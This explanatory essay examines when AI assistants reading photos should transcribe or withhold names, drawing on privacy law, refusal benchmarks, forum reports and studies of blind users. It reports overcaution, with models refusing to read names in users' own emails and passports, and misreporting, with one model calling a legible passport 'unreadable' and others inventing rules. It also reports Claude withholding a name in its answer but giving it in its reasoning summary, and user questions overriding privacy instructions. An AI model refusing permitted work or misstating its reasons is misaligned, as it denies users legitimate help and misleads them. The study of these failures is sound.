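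Reading Priya's badge involves her face in one sense, because the vision encoder processes the whole photo, including her face. An American appeals court considered a similar issue in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), which concerned a man who appeared in Facebook photos but had no account. The software had created a numerical signature of his face to check for a match. The court held that the signature was not a biometric identifier because it could not identify him. There is a good argument that the same reasoning covers an assistant that reads the badge and never matches the face, though the court wasn't considering a vision-language model.

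### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA, the American health privacy law of 1996, covers the information on the prescription bottle only when certain organizations handle it. Its privacy rule applies to health insurers, to healthcare clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats, and to healthcare providers that send information electronically for purposes such as billing. It also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle patient information on their behalf.

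If the clinic were in the United States, HIPAA would apply to the clinic and the pharmacy that filled the prescription, but not to the visitor, who could legally read or photograph Bell's label as far as HIPAA is concerned. It generally wouldn't apply to the company behind his chatbot either, because the company would be working for him, not the clinic. A stranger's photo of the label can therefore contain health data under the GDPR but fall outside HIPAA.

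If the receptionist uploads the photo to do her job, however, the clinic would be disclosing patient information to the assistant's provider. The clinic would normally need a contract that makes the provider a business associate, and an ordinary consumer account wouldn't include one.

The clinic also has to take reasonable care over what visitors can see. HIPAA permits some incidental disclosure, and official guidance allows clinics to use sign-in sheets and call patients' names in a waiting room. A monitor showing patient records to people in the waiting room would be harder to defend. Priya's badge doesn't raise this problem, because HIPAA protects information about patients and the badge names her as an employee.

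HIPAA also has a list of details that an organisation can remove to make patient records anonymous. The list has separate entries for names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints, so an organisation that blurred every face but left the names readable would not meet the standard.

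## What assistants do when asked

Company rules don't make clear whether several of the possible answers about the clinic photo are allowed. Published tests only partly show what assistants do in practice, because most used either faces with no name attached or documents with nobody in the picture. The tests suggest that assistants usually read out a name when asked to, but are more likely to refuse when asked who someone is.

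### OpenAI's first refusal figures

The 98% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-4V measured its responses to faces. For public figures, the company used two public sets of celebrity photos, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild, and a set of pictures of members of Congress. It also reported that it could reduce the model's accuracy on these requests to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five answers, so random guesses would have been right about 20% of the time. The 0% score therefore reflects training to refuse and doesn't show whom the model could recognise.

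OpenAI gave no separate figure for photos in which a badge or caption supplied the name. A model could have scored perfectly on this test while refusing to name someone wearing a legible name badge.

Early users asked who people were. OpenAI gave more than a thousand testers access over three months and sampled their requests from July and August 2023. In 20% of the sample, users wanted a general explanation or description of an image. OpenAI's examples of these requests include "who is this?", but it did not report how many were about people or how many of the photos contained a name.

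In the same document, OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and left open whether a model should identify a historical figure such as Alan Turing. A user on the company's forum argued in *Person identification evaluations* that withholding the names of famous people, especially dead ones, was unnecessary. Someone replied that refusing to identify anyone was the simplest policy, because otherwise somebody would have to decide who counted as prominent.

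### Refusals to read documents

In 2023 and 2024, developers also complained on the forum that OpenAI's models wouldn't read names plainly written in images. In *GPT-4 Vision Refuses to extract Info from Images?*, a developer described uploading a screenshot of an email and asking for the names and addresses in it. The model refused, and when he asked why, it replied that it wasn't allowed to extract personal data, including company names, from images. He objected that he could see the names himself and that OCR software had done this job for decades. He wrote that he couldn't even build an app to scan business cards under such a rule.

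Another developer replied that the next request might be to work out from a thousand surveillance images where a journalist was. That is a good reason to be careful about tracking people, but it doesn't explain refusing to copy an email address from a user's own screenshot.

The behaviour was also inconsistent. The first developer found that the model read the text or refused depending on how he worded the request. A third developer couldn't get it to extract the text of a receipt, although a Google model read the company's registration number from the same image.

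A developer reported a similar problem with identity documents in *GPT-4o ~ Image-to-text of IDs or passports*. He had been using the model to copy details from passports and identity cards into a database, with satisfactory results, until one day it began declining on the grounds that it couldn't help with processing personal data. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its policy or the model.

In the thread *GPTs accepting images (or ChatGPT or API too) that have personal identifying*, a developer described uploading the photo page of his own passport. His custom version of ChatGPT rejected it as "unreadable", while an ordinary ChatGPT session rejected it for security reasons. Someone who got only the first answer would probably take a sharper photo and try again. Another developer said OpenAI's support team had told him that extracting personal information from identity cards "may not align"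 with the company's usage policies, which he took to mean it wasn't allowed. By January 2025, OpenAI's instructions for Operator expressly allowed transcription of identity cards.

These reports are anecdotes, and people go to a forum when something fails, so the threads don't show how often the models do read a passport. The models' explanations are even weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of a rule that doesn't exist. But the reports show that a refusal to read text could affect someone with an ordinary reason for asking, including a man with his own passport.

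### Famous faces

In July 2025 a blogger asked six models to name every notable person in four pictures, from left to right. He used a photo of a well-known politician, one of himself, one of a technology executive walking with his wife, and a film poster with four actors in costume.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, naming everyone in the three celebrity pictures correctly and in order. Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named the politician, but of these only Qwen also named the couple correctly and in order. Llama swapped the couple's names, and Mistral mistook the wife for a woman who had worked with her husband and looked nothing like her.

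GPT-4.1 refused all four requests. Claude Sonnet 4 described each picture without naming anybody. Under different instructions, both models named the politician, the couple and the actors, though Claude swapped two of the actors' names. Both had evidently been withholding names they could produce. None of the six models named the blogger, who isn't famous. Mistral's reply to him was that it couldn't identify people in images, although it had just identified a politician in one.

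This comparison tested faces much more than text, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. The poster is the test most like a badge, because it contained clues to which film it advertised. Claude gave the film's title but not the cast. Llama and Mistral also recognised the film's subject, but then listed actors from earlier films about the same characters. A correct clue led them to the wrong names, and an assistant might make the same mistake with a badge if it recognised the clinic's logo and named a nurse from an old staff list.

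The small 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched the web using clues in photos addressed context more directly. A user uploaded photos of five public figures. Three photos contained clues to the person's identity, and two contained almost none.

Claude named one person in its first answer. She was at what looked like a conference, standing beside a companion whose shirt had the name of his online channel printed on it. The channel name helped Claude work out who she was, although it didn't refer to her. For the other two photos with clues, a conference in one and a person's tattoos in the other, Claude declined to name the person in its answer but gave the name in the reasoning summary shown to the user. For the two photos with almost no clues, Claude gave no name in either place.

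The pattern suggests that Claude relied more on context than on faces, and that it withheld the answer more reliably than the steps leading to it. Even one clear exception to Anthropic's rule against naming people matters. But there were only five photos and no control, such as the same photo with a blank shirt. The user also varied his wording, and told Claude that the woman it named had had security problems, which might have made the request seem protective. Everyone in the photos was famous, and Claude would have had much less to connect the clues to with a private person such as Priya.

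### Reading a name and matching it to a face

Sun and colleagues published the benchmark closest to the clinic photo. Besides their profiles of synthetic people, they collected 1,119 images, including identity cards, medical records and bank cards, and wrote 7,414 questions in English and Chinese. For a reading question, the model had to say whether an image contained a name and, if so, what it was. For a matching question, it received several identity records and a separate picture of a face, and had to give the name that went with the face.

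The table shows the results in English for the five commercial models, rounded to whole percentages. An answer to a reading question counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Model | Refused to read identity details | Read them correctly | Refused to match name and face | Matched them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 65% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 69% | 39% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 78% | 8% | 87% |
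| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% | 10% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 67% | 3% | 82% |

All five models refused more often when asked to match names and faces than when asked to read text, and the gap is large for the two OpenAI models. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because other figures in the same paper show GPT-5 refusing only 1.8% of all the English reading questions. By either set of figures, GPT-5 usually read private text when asked.

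Refusing to match a name to a face differs from refusing to match a badge to its wearer, because only the first task requires comparing faces. In a third kind of question in the benchmark, which involves no faces, the assistant sees a bank card and must say whose it is, using a written list of people and their card numbers. GPT-5 refused 11% of these questions in English and GPT-4o 24%, while Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none. GPT-5's lower rate here suggests that faces account for some of its refusals on the other tasks, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

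None of the five commercial models refused more than 3% of the English requests to read details from medical material. GPT-5 was much stricter about questions that asked it to infer something about a named person, such as whether Amy's test results showed an illness. It answered only 1.2% of these correctly and apparently refused 92.6%. The paper lists that refusal rate under a different task, which asked whether two images showed the same person, but GPT-5 answered 57.5% of those questions correctly, so it can't have refused 92.6% of them. The two column headings are probably swapped.

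If that interpretation is right, GPT-5 would probably transcribe the label on W. Bell's bottle but decline to answer a question about his medical condition. The visitor could then look up what the drug treats.

Refusals also varied with settings unrelated to privacy. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 35% of the English linking tasks when set to reason briefly and 69% when set to reason at length. At the medium setting, it refused 43% in English and 56% in Chinese. When it answered, it was right about 91% of the time, so its low overall scores mostly reflect refusals.

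*MMPB* reports a different kind of evasion. GPT-4o saw a reference photo labelled with a made-up name, then had to say whether the same person was in a second picture. It answered "Unknown". *MMPB* also includes the statement that leading models avoid "associating a name with a face", but this is GPT-4o's own explanation of its answer, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI or anyone else trained a model. The answer is still consistent with the refusals in the table.

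### When instructions don't hold

A company or developer can also instruct a model to keep names private, but models don't reliably obey. For *MMDT* (2025), researchers gave models scanned documents and told them that any names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers were private. The models were supposed to refuse questions they could answer only by revealing those details. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused in 57.5% of cases, and every other model refused far less often. Several open models always tried to answer. The researchers concluded that a user's question tended to override the instruction.

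Chen and colleagues tested models on pictures of loan and job application forms. They gave a softer instruction, telling models to reply with a short fixed apology if they couldn't answer for privacy reasons. Idefics2, an open model, gave the correct email address in 84% of cases when asked directly and never refused. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, refused 99% of the time and never gave the address. Neither would be much use to an office, since Idefics2 would give out anyone's details and LLaVA-1.5 couldn't help a hiring manager contact an applicant.

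The wording of the task also mattered. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 to write a caption using the email address instead of stating it, refusals fell to 72% and the model disclosed the address in 13% of cases. Training made at least as much difference. Idefics2's 84% came from a version the researchers fine-tuned on made-up personal data. Two versions they trained by other methods disclosed the address in 45% and 40% of cases.

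These models are older, and the tests focused more on contact details and social security numbers than on names. The results still suggest that an instruction like Anthropic's "face blind" prompt would have been less reliable than its wording implied.

### Counting refusals that shouldn't happen

Refusals count as good results in most of these benchmarks. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models and scored each from 0 to 100 on how well it avoided leaking private information, with refusals raising the score. GPT-4o got 61.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 30.5. An assistant that refused to read anything would score very well, even though it would also refuse to tell a nurse what her own badge said.

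Elsewhere in the same benchmark, some open models did better than the commercial ones on basic questions about people in pictures, such as their age or gender. Zhang and colleagues attribute the commercial models' lower scores to safety training that made them more cautious.

The questions by Sun and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they include no set of harmless requests that a model ought to answer. Still, one result looks like over-refusal. Some of their questions were only about which types of identifier an image contained, so "a name and a face" would have been a sufficient answer. GPT-5 refused 29% of these in English, far more than it refused when asked to read the details out. In Chinese it refused fewer than 1%, a difference that is hard to explain by any privacy rule.

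*DUAL-Bench* (2025) measures over-refusal in vision-language models and also records "safe completions", in which a model helps with the harmless part of a request without doing the harmful part. For the man with the parcel, that would mean reading out the label with a warning that the name may not be his. The GPT-5 models refused only about 3% of the harmful requests, but their best rate of safe completions was 12.9%. In one example from a high-risk category, GPT-5 produced unsafe content. Models also tended to answer directly when a request could defame someone. The benchmark lists both defamation and privacy as categories to which models are not very sensitive.

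*MPCI-Bench* (2026) takes account of who receives the information. It starts with 2,318 photos and uses a language model to write two situations for each, one in which sharing a private detail is appropriate and one in which it isn't. It then expands these into stories and simulated tasks for an AI agent. Because both situations in a pair use the same photo, a model can't score well by treating certain objects as always private. For example, a patient might send a photo of her prescription label to her pharmacist in one situation, while a colleague might pass it round the office in the other. This design is closer to the real problem than a count of refusals, but it varies the circumstances of sharing without changing the writing in the photo.

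### An experiment with one badge

None of these tests would show whether an assistant that names Priya is reading her badge, or whether one that refuses is reacting to the name, the face or the question. A fairly simple experiment could. *Answer It or Not?* (2026), a paper on deliberately altered images, already has separate questions about what full name appears in an image and whether that name can be used to identify the person shown.

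Suppose researchers photograph a volunteer, Helen Marsh, wearing a badge with her full name. They make three versions of the photo, one with the name legible, one with it blurred, and one with it replaced by "Joan Pike" in the same lettering. They pair each version with two requests, "Read the text" and "Who is this?", and give an assistant each of the six combinations in a new conversation. They turn off web search and remove the file name and location data, so the assistant has only the picture to go on.

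The answers to "Who is this?" would be the most informative:

| Name legible | Name blurred | Name replaced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | No name | Joan Pike | The assistant takes the name from the badge |
| Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh | It recognises her or has some other source |
| Helen Marsh | An invented name | Joan Pike | It reads the badge if it can and guesses if it can't |
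| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The question or the face triggers the refusal |
| Refuses | Says it can't see a name | Refuses | The legible name triggers the refusal |

The researchers would have to record how each answer is worded as well as the name it gives. "The badge reads 'Joan Pike'" accurately transcribes the badge in the altered photo, but "She is Joan Pike" misidentifies the wearer. An assistant that gives the second answer has read the badge correctly but treated it as sufficient proof of who she is.

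If an assistant reads the badge when asked but refuses to say who the woman is, it is following something like the narrow version of Anthropic's rule, which allows transcription and blocks attribution. If it refuses both requests, it may be applying the broad version. Since Helen has agreed to the test and the badge contains nothing sensitive, refusing to read it would be over-refusal under any rule that permits transcription. If the assistant gives a name when asked only to read the blurred badge, the problem is that it made the name up, whatever its policy on identity.

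A single photo wouldn't be enough, because an odd angle or an unusual surname could affect every answer. With 100 volunteers and one photo of each, the researchers could compare rates. Say the assistant gives the printed name for 96 of the legible badges when asked to read the text, and for 40 when asked who the person is. The difference is 56 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, its standard error is

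√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.053

or about 5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46 to 66. (These figures are invented.) A gap that size would be strong evidence that the question, and not the assistant's ability to read, was producing the refusals.

Because the volunteers are private individuals, this is a good test of reading text but a poor test of face recognition. If the assistant never names Helen from the blurred photo, it may be avoiding facial recognition, or it may never have seen her before. To tell which, the researchers would need a consenting public figure whose face the model can probably recognize. A badge reading "Joan Pike" on that person would be especially useful, because the face and the badge would identify different people.

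Two more versions of the photo would make the experiment more like the situation in the waiting room. In one, Helen's face would be turned away, so the researchers could check whether a visible face makes the assistant refuse to read the badge, as the literal wording of the "face blind" prompt would require. In the other, she would have no badge, and her name would be printed on a bottle on the next chair. A careful assistant would still read the name when asked for the text, but should be much less willing to say that the name was hers.

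## When to read a name out and when to withhold it

Whether an assistant should read out a name depends a good deal on why the user can't read it himself. Reading a nurse's badge to a blind visitor at a clinic tells him what the other patients can already see. But if a sighted user photographed her through a window from across the street, the assistant would be giving him a name he couldn't have read by looking. The badge is the same in both photos, so the assistant may not be able to tell which kind of user it has.

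### The case for reading

The user already has the photo, so a refusal keeps nothing from him if he can read the badge himself. Otherwise he can try another tool, since ordinary OCR programs transcribe names regardless of purpose. Refusing to transcribe therefore protects Priya only from people who can't read the badge and don't try another tool.

Many ordinary tasks also require names. A receptionist needs a name to file a form, and a business card is of little use without one. In a shared house, someone sorting the post with an assistant needs it to read out the name on each letter, including the names of housemates who aren't there, to tell whose letter it is.

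Refusing to read text to a blind person may not keep it private, because he then has to show it to somebody else. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 Americans who were blind or had low vision about how they use generative AI with private material. One said that if she needed a tax document read at night, she wouldn't want to wake her family or show it to a volunteer. She trusted AI less than her family but more than a stranger. Another used Be My AI and ChatGPT to go through a mammogram report. Before, she would have asked her sister to ask her brother-in-law.

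Others disagreed. One participant kept medical records away from AI and preferred help from her family or Aira, a service whose agents work under confidentiality agreements. All 21 participants already used generative AI, a condition of taking part, so the interviews leave out blind people who avoid it altogether.

### What blind people photograph

The best figures on private content in photos come from VizWiz, an app that let blind people send a photo and a spoken question to remote helpers. In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) marked every private area in 13,626 of the app's photos and found private content in 5,537 of them. When the photos that earlier researchers had already checked and published are included, about 12% of 44,799 photos showed something private.

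Text made up 58% of the private areas, most often on loose papers, computer screens and letters. The rest were objects, mainly faces. For 1,403 of the private photos, the researchers also had the user's question, and they judged whether it would become unanswerable if the private content were gone. It would have in 62% of cases. The share varied enormously with what was in the picture:

| Private content in the photo | Questions that needed it |
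|---|---|
| Pill bottle or box | 83% |
| Letter | 81% |
| Credit card | 75% |
| Face | about 19% |
| Licence plate | about 12% |
| Framed picture | about 11% |

An assistant that ignored every face would have failed about one in five of the questions about photos with faces in them, while one that ignored the writing on pill bottles would have failed five out of six questions about pill bottles. This is a good reason not to apply a rule about faces to text.

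Only about 1 in 40 of the questions VizWiz users asked needed private content to answer. Gurari and colleagues think this undercounts the need, because many blind people would rather go without help than share something private. Their categories describe the kind of object but not whose details were on it, so the figures don't show how many of the letters belonged to someone else.

Researchers can't publish real bank statements and prescriptions, so a later project used props. *Disability-First Design and Creation of A Dataset Showing Private Visual Information* (2023) introduced BIV-Priv, a collection of 1,176 pictures that 26 blind photographers took of objects such as fake medical bills. In *BIV-Priv-Seg*, Tseng, Sharma and colleagues (2024) outlined the private objects in 1,028 of the pictures. Almost three-quarters of the objects had readable text.

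About 18% of the pictures showed no private object, in some cases because the paper was lying blank side up. Capturing a private object by accident is the more worrying mistake, because a letter can easily be in a blind person's photo without being its subject. The photographers deliberately put the object in the background of half the pictures, and only 32% of the private objects largely overlapped with what a computer model identified as the most noticeable part of the scene.

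### What blind users ask for

Be My AI's trial started with nearly 200 testers in March 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. The company planned to allow such descriptions "without identifying people by name", and hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do. It left open whether its rules on identifying people should give blind users special consideration.

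The testers wanted only what a sighted person could see. That would include the name on a badge, but OpenAI's plan for descriptions without names made no exception for badges.

Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed did want names. One complained that an assistant described her photo as showing "two people" when she needed to know that Jennifer was on the left and Rita on the right. Another wanted to verify who was in a picture before she posted it. Both requests are for attribution, but they concern the users' own friends, whose names the users could supply themselves.

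The participants were also concerned about other people's privacy. One used an app to check whether there was a child in her photo before she shared it. Another wasn't sure how to handle a roommate's sensitive belongings if they appeared in a picture. An assistant that reads everything aloud would not suit these users either.

### The case for withholding

Priya agreed to wear a badge at work, where patients need to know who is treating them, but not to be in a stranger's photo or in a search based on it. R. Tanner and W. Bell agreed to even less. None of them can object to an answer they never hear about. Nobody can take a name back once the user has it, but if the assistant withholds one by mistake, the user can usually ask again or ask a person.

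A model may also reveal information that someone didn't know was in a photo they already had. For example, it may zoom in and read out an address that the visitor never noticed. The address was in the photo all along, but he couldn't use it until the model read it out.

Automation also matters because it makes collecting names in bulk much faster. Suppose somebody photographs the crowd at a trade union conference, and 2,000 of the badges are readable. Typing out the names at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, but a short program that sends the photos to a model might finish in about an hour. Reading any one of those badges is harmless, but the full list shows who probably belongs to a union, and the GDPR protects union membership as strictly as health data.

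Then there is search, since a transcription that looks trivial can supply the missing search term.

Supporters of withholding can also use the argument about the user's own eyesight for their side. If the user can read the badge, he loses almost nothing when the assistant refuses, and if he can't, the assistant would be giving him information he lacked. This is persuasive for a sighted visitor with a photo taken from a distance. It fails for blind users and for a sighted clerk with 300 forms, who can read every name but doesn't have time to type them.

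### How much risk transcription adds

OpenAI's rules let its assistant transform material that the user supplies, on the grounds that this adds little risk. A rough formula shows when that is true. If *q* is the chance that the user would have read the text anyway, and *h* is the harm if he learns it, then

added risk = (1 − *q*) × *h*

OpenAI's reasoning holds for the nurse's badge but is wrong for the address on the envelope. For the badge, say *q* is 0.95 and *h* is 1, so reading it out adds 0.05. For the envelope, say *q* is 0.05 and *h* is 10, because an address leads straight to someone's door. Reading it out adds 9.5, or 190 times as much. These figures are invented, and the harm scores are especially arbitrary. But even if the two were equally harmful, the envelope would add 19 times as much risk, because the visitor was so unlikely to have read it.

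For blind users, *q* is zero for everything, so the formula rates reading the nurse's badge to a blind patient as riskier than reading it to a sighted one. It makes more sense to set *q* by what a sighted person in the same place would have read, which is the comparison Be My AI's testers made. A sighted patient would read the nurse's badge but wouldn't normally bend over a stranger's chair to read a pill bottle. He would read his own pill bottle and post, so an assistant should be willing to read those to a blind patient in full.

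Someone could abuse this standard by falsely claiming to be blind, and an assistant can't check. Limiting the full service to special apps wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone can install them and most of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also used ordinary ChatGPT.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps to explain why the same words can be fine in one answer and wrong in another. On this view, privacy requires information to move in ways that suit the setting it came from, rather than to stay secret. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but not the patient's employer.

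Nissenbaum describes any such transfer by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the terms of the transfer. The terms might be that the recipient keeps a confidence, or that the subject has consented. Changing just one of the five can turn an acceptable transfer into a violation. For the clinic photo, the usual transfers look something like this:

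| Object | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | Nurse and clinic | Patients and visitors | Priya N. | First name, initial and job | So that people can address her or report a problem |
| Pill bottle | Pharmacy | The patient or his carer | W. Bell | Name, drug and dose | In confidence, for treatment |
| Envelope | Whoever wrote the letter | Postal workers and the household | R. Tanner | Name and home address | For delivery |
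| Video call | The two callers | Each other and clinic staff | Lena and Dr Abbott | Names and faces | For the call |

Reading the badge to a patient in the clinic fits the first row. Reading the bottle's label to Bell himself doesn't change who receives the information, but reading it to the visitor does, and that breaks the confidence even though the label is in plain view. The theory is most useful here because, under it, information visible in public isn't automatically free for any use.

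There is some evidence that people think this way. *Visual Content Considered Private by People Who Are Blind* (Stangl, Shiroma and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier survey of 155 people who were blind or had low vision. Respondents' concern about sharing a picture depended on their relationship with the recipient and on whether the picture showed them or someone else.

The visitor's upload is a transfer as well. By the time the assistant decides whether to answer, the company that runs it has already received a picture of Bell's prescription, and refusing doesn't undo that. Nissenbaum distrusts a new practice that departs from established norms unless it serves the purposes of the setting better than those norms do. Sending a photo of a badge through a company's servers is new, but it serves the badge's purpose if it lets a blind patient learn who is treating her. That argument is much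 harder to make for a photo of a stranger's pill bottle.

The theory's main weakness here is that it depends on facts an assistant often lacks, such as whether its user is Bell or the man sitting opposite him. The norms may also be in dispute, as they were when hospital staff covered their surnames with stickers and their managers told them not to.

### Four requests

A blind man who photographs a pill bottle and asks what it says needs all of the text, including the patient's name, because his wife's bottle may feel the same as his. Gurari and colleagues similarly say that sharing a private label may be a lesser evil than taking the wrong pills. The assistant can't be sure whose bottle it is, but there are clues. The label faces the camera and fills the picture, and he may have given his name. In the clinic photo, by contrast, the bottle is small and sits on a chair next to somebody who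 isn't the user.

In his case, a misreading is more dangerous than a breach of privacy. A participant interviewed by Sharma and colleagues got several positive readings of her pregnancy test from an AI tool, then a negative one after she took more pictures. The assistant should point out any part of the label it can't read and suggest that he check with a pharmacist before taking anything.

Other people may also be able to hear. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) lists overheard screen-reader audio as one way blind people disclose things involuntarily. If he is using his phone's speaker in the waiting room, everyone there will hear what he takes if the assistant reads everything out, so an assistant in voice mode could sensibly ask before it starts.

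The patient who wants to thank a nurse is an easier case. She asks what the badge says so that she can write a card, and "The badge reads 'Priya N., RN'" is enough. Helping her begin the card with "Dear Priya" attributes the name to the nurse, but the badge is good evidence and a mistake would cause only mild embarrassment. The assistant doesn't need to look for the surname, since the clinic can deliver a card with a first name on it.

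A clerk with a stack of application forms needs every name in the right field. This is bulk transcription, like the list of union members, but it is acceptable because the applicants sent in their forms for the office to process. Sharma and colleagues interviewed blind people, including a man whose job involved reviewing documents to decide who was eligible for benefits. An assistant that wouldn't read names would make it harder for him to do work that his sighted colleagues do without thinking.

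The clerk's employer has to decide whether the forms may go to an outside company. Another participant was keeping student records out of Gemini for now, and a third would ask his boss before using AI on confidential papers. The assistant can't settle the employer's question by refusing, because it has already received the form.

Finally, a man uploads the clinic photo and asks who the nurse is and where she lives. The assistant should decline to search for her home. It should also withhold her first name, though this is less obvious because he may be able to read the badge himself. He has said he wants to find out where she lives, and her name would be the first step in that search. The assistant shouldn't pretend that it can't see the badge. Withholding the name does him little harm, because if he is an old friend, he can leave a message at the clinic, and the assistant can suggest that.

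### Choosing between the answers

| Answer | Example | Works well for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcription | Every line of the label or form | A blind man's own medicine, office forms | It can include people the user didn't ask about |
| Transcription without attribution | "The badge reads 'Priya N., RN'" | Thanking the nurse | The user may still assume the name is the wearer's |
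| Mentioning the badge without the name | "She is wearing a name badge" | General descriptions | A blind user has to ask a second question |
| Declining the lookup | "I won't help find where she lives" | Questions about someone's home or private life | A user who has the name can search for himself |
| Refusing altogether | "I can't help with this photo" | Requests that are plainly part of harming someone | The user loses harmless help as well |

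An assistant can combine most of these. It can read the badge to the grateful patient and still decline to find the nurse's surname, or describe the whole waiting room and leave out what is on the bottle. Complete refusal is rarely the best choice, because usually only a small part of a photo needs protecting. Refusing to describe the clinic photo at all, for example, would keep the user from finding out where the reception desk is.

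Careful wording can keep the assistant from attributing someone else's prescription to the man in the chair, but it doesn't protect the person named on the label. "The label reads 'W. Bell', but it doesn't show whose bottle it is" still gives a stranger Bell's name. If the assistant also reads out the drug and dose, it exposes Bell as fully as a direct identification would.

### Names nobody asked for

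Most users who upload a photo of a waiting room ask for a description or what the sign says, not for anyone's name. If the assistant also reads an envelope in the photo and adds that R. Tanner lives at 8 Quay Street, it has volunteered an address to a user who may never have noticed the envelope. A request for a name is at least some evidence that the user needs it, and here the assistant doesn't have even that. In the VizWiz photos, 38% of the questions about pictures with private content could be answered without using that content.

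Stangl and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study. They asked 18 blind people to rate their concern about 21 kinds of private content, including names, on a scale from "doesn't faze me" to changing their behaviour immediately. Each person rated every kind once as content that had become public and four times as content shared, knowingly or unknowingly, with a human helper or an AI service, so one person could give the same name on an envelope five different ratings.

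A strict rule against volunteering names would be unfair to blind users, though, because they can't ask about a badge they don't know is there. Mentioning the badge without the name mostly solves this. A blind patient who hears "A nurse in blue scrubs is standing on the left, wearing a name badge" can decide whether to ask for the name.

The same kind of answer helps people checking a photo before they post it. A participant in Sharma and colleagues' interviews used Be My AI to make sure his apartment number wasn't visible in a picture he was making for a friend's birthday. For that purpose, the user needs only "an envelope with a readable address is on the table."

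But the assistant should sometimes volunteer the name. If a blind man who has given his name as Bell asks whether to take two pills from the bottle in his hand, he needs to know that the name on the label is Turner.

### Public events and unverifiable intentions

The user who tested Claude on five photos of public figures also proposed a rule for when an assistant should search for someone's identity. The assistant would block the search if nothing in the photo or the request points to a public figure, a public event or the media, or if the user's wording suggests surveillance, harassment or doxxing. It would allow the search if the clues show a public event. The tester thought this rule would probably allow the search for a commentator speaking at a political conference, and perhaps the one for a woman at a gathering of video creators.

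The proposal applies only to searches, so an assistant that followed it could read Priya's badge but couldn't search for her surname. That seems right for the clinic, and it is also better than refusing to name a speaker whose name was on the programme.

But many people at public events aren't public figures. A trade conference has a few speakers and perhaps a thousand people in the audience, all wearing badges with their full names. Protests are public too, and the people at them may have very good reasons not to want their names searched. The rule would work better if it depended on the person's role, because a speaker on stage has accepted public attention in a way that an audience member hasn't.

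The part about the user's wording has a different problem, which is that people lie. The tester's own prompts show how easy that is, since one presented the request as a trivia quiz. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 people who ask an assistant to read a badge mean some harm. If it asks for a reason, perhaps 20 of them will give themselves away. The other 80 will claim to be writing thank-you cards, and 99,900 harmless users will have had to explain themselves. (These figures are also invented.)

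It is therefore safer to judge a request mainly by what the answer would let someone do. Even those 80 people could do little harm with a first name from a badge, but they could do a great deal with a home address. If a user reveals a bad intention, the assistant should still act accordingly, but it can't treat an innocent explanation as proof of a good one.

Some honest users won't get all the information they ask for. A woman who finds a purse on a bus might upload the driving licence inside and ask for the owner's phone number, which is nearly the same request as the stranger's. She has a good reason, but someone else could make up the same story. The assistant can read her the name and suggest handing the purse to the bus company or the police, who can find the owner without giving her the number.

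### Masking names before the model sees them

An app can also cover names before it sends a photo to a model. Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blanket Masking*, built a system for blind users' photos called FiG-Priv, which works roughly as follows:

1. A model finds an object that may carry private information, such as a letter, and traces its outline.
2. The system tries rotating the object to different angles and keeps the one that looks the right way up.
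3. An OCR program and a vision-language model both locate and read the text.
4. Another model sorts each piece of text into a category, such as name, address or account number.
5. The system works out where the risky pieces are in the original photo and covers them with black.

To decide what counts as risky, the researchers used a database of 5,906 news stories about identity theft. They mapped which personal details had exposed other details, as when a thief uses an address to steal mail, and ranked them with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Names and addresses scored high. But the scores depend on money lost to identity theft, so they don't reflect other concerns, such as a nurse's fear that a patient will follow her home.

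Two people rated the masking of each of 168 photos from 1 (useless) to 5 (perfect). Covering the whole object scored 4.2 on average, covering all the private text on it 4.0, and covering only the high-risk details 3.9. The system missed some names, including one on a partly visible credit card and one in the body of a letter, but these quality ratings don't show how many. Some photos were too blurred for the model to interpret, but a person could still read them.

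One missed name can defeat the purpose. If a system catches 90% of names and its mistakes are independent, it covers all five names in the clinic photo only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

There are more figures on misses and false alarms for whole objects than for names. Tseng and colleagues asked two systems to find private objects in their 1,028 pictures. The systems located 56% and 70% of the objects when the prompt named the kind of object, but only 8% and 31% when it referred just to "a private object". Both did much worse on small objects than on large ones, so they are more likely to miss an envelope in the background.

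False alarms were worse. One system marked something in every picture that had no private object. The other, GLaMM, did best when the prompt listed all the kinds of private object, but even then it correctly marked nothing in only 18% of these pictures. With the same prompt, it marked something in 74% of the pictures that did contain a private object.

In a set of 1,000 photos of which 12% contain something private, as in the VizWiz collection, GLaMM would warn about 89 or so of the 120 private photos and 724 of the 880 others. Only 11% of the photos it warned about would be private, slightly lower than the 12% among all the photos, so its warnings wouldn't help a user find the private ones. These were 2024 systems, and a photo of a letter lying face down is an unusually hard test. A current model would probably do better.

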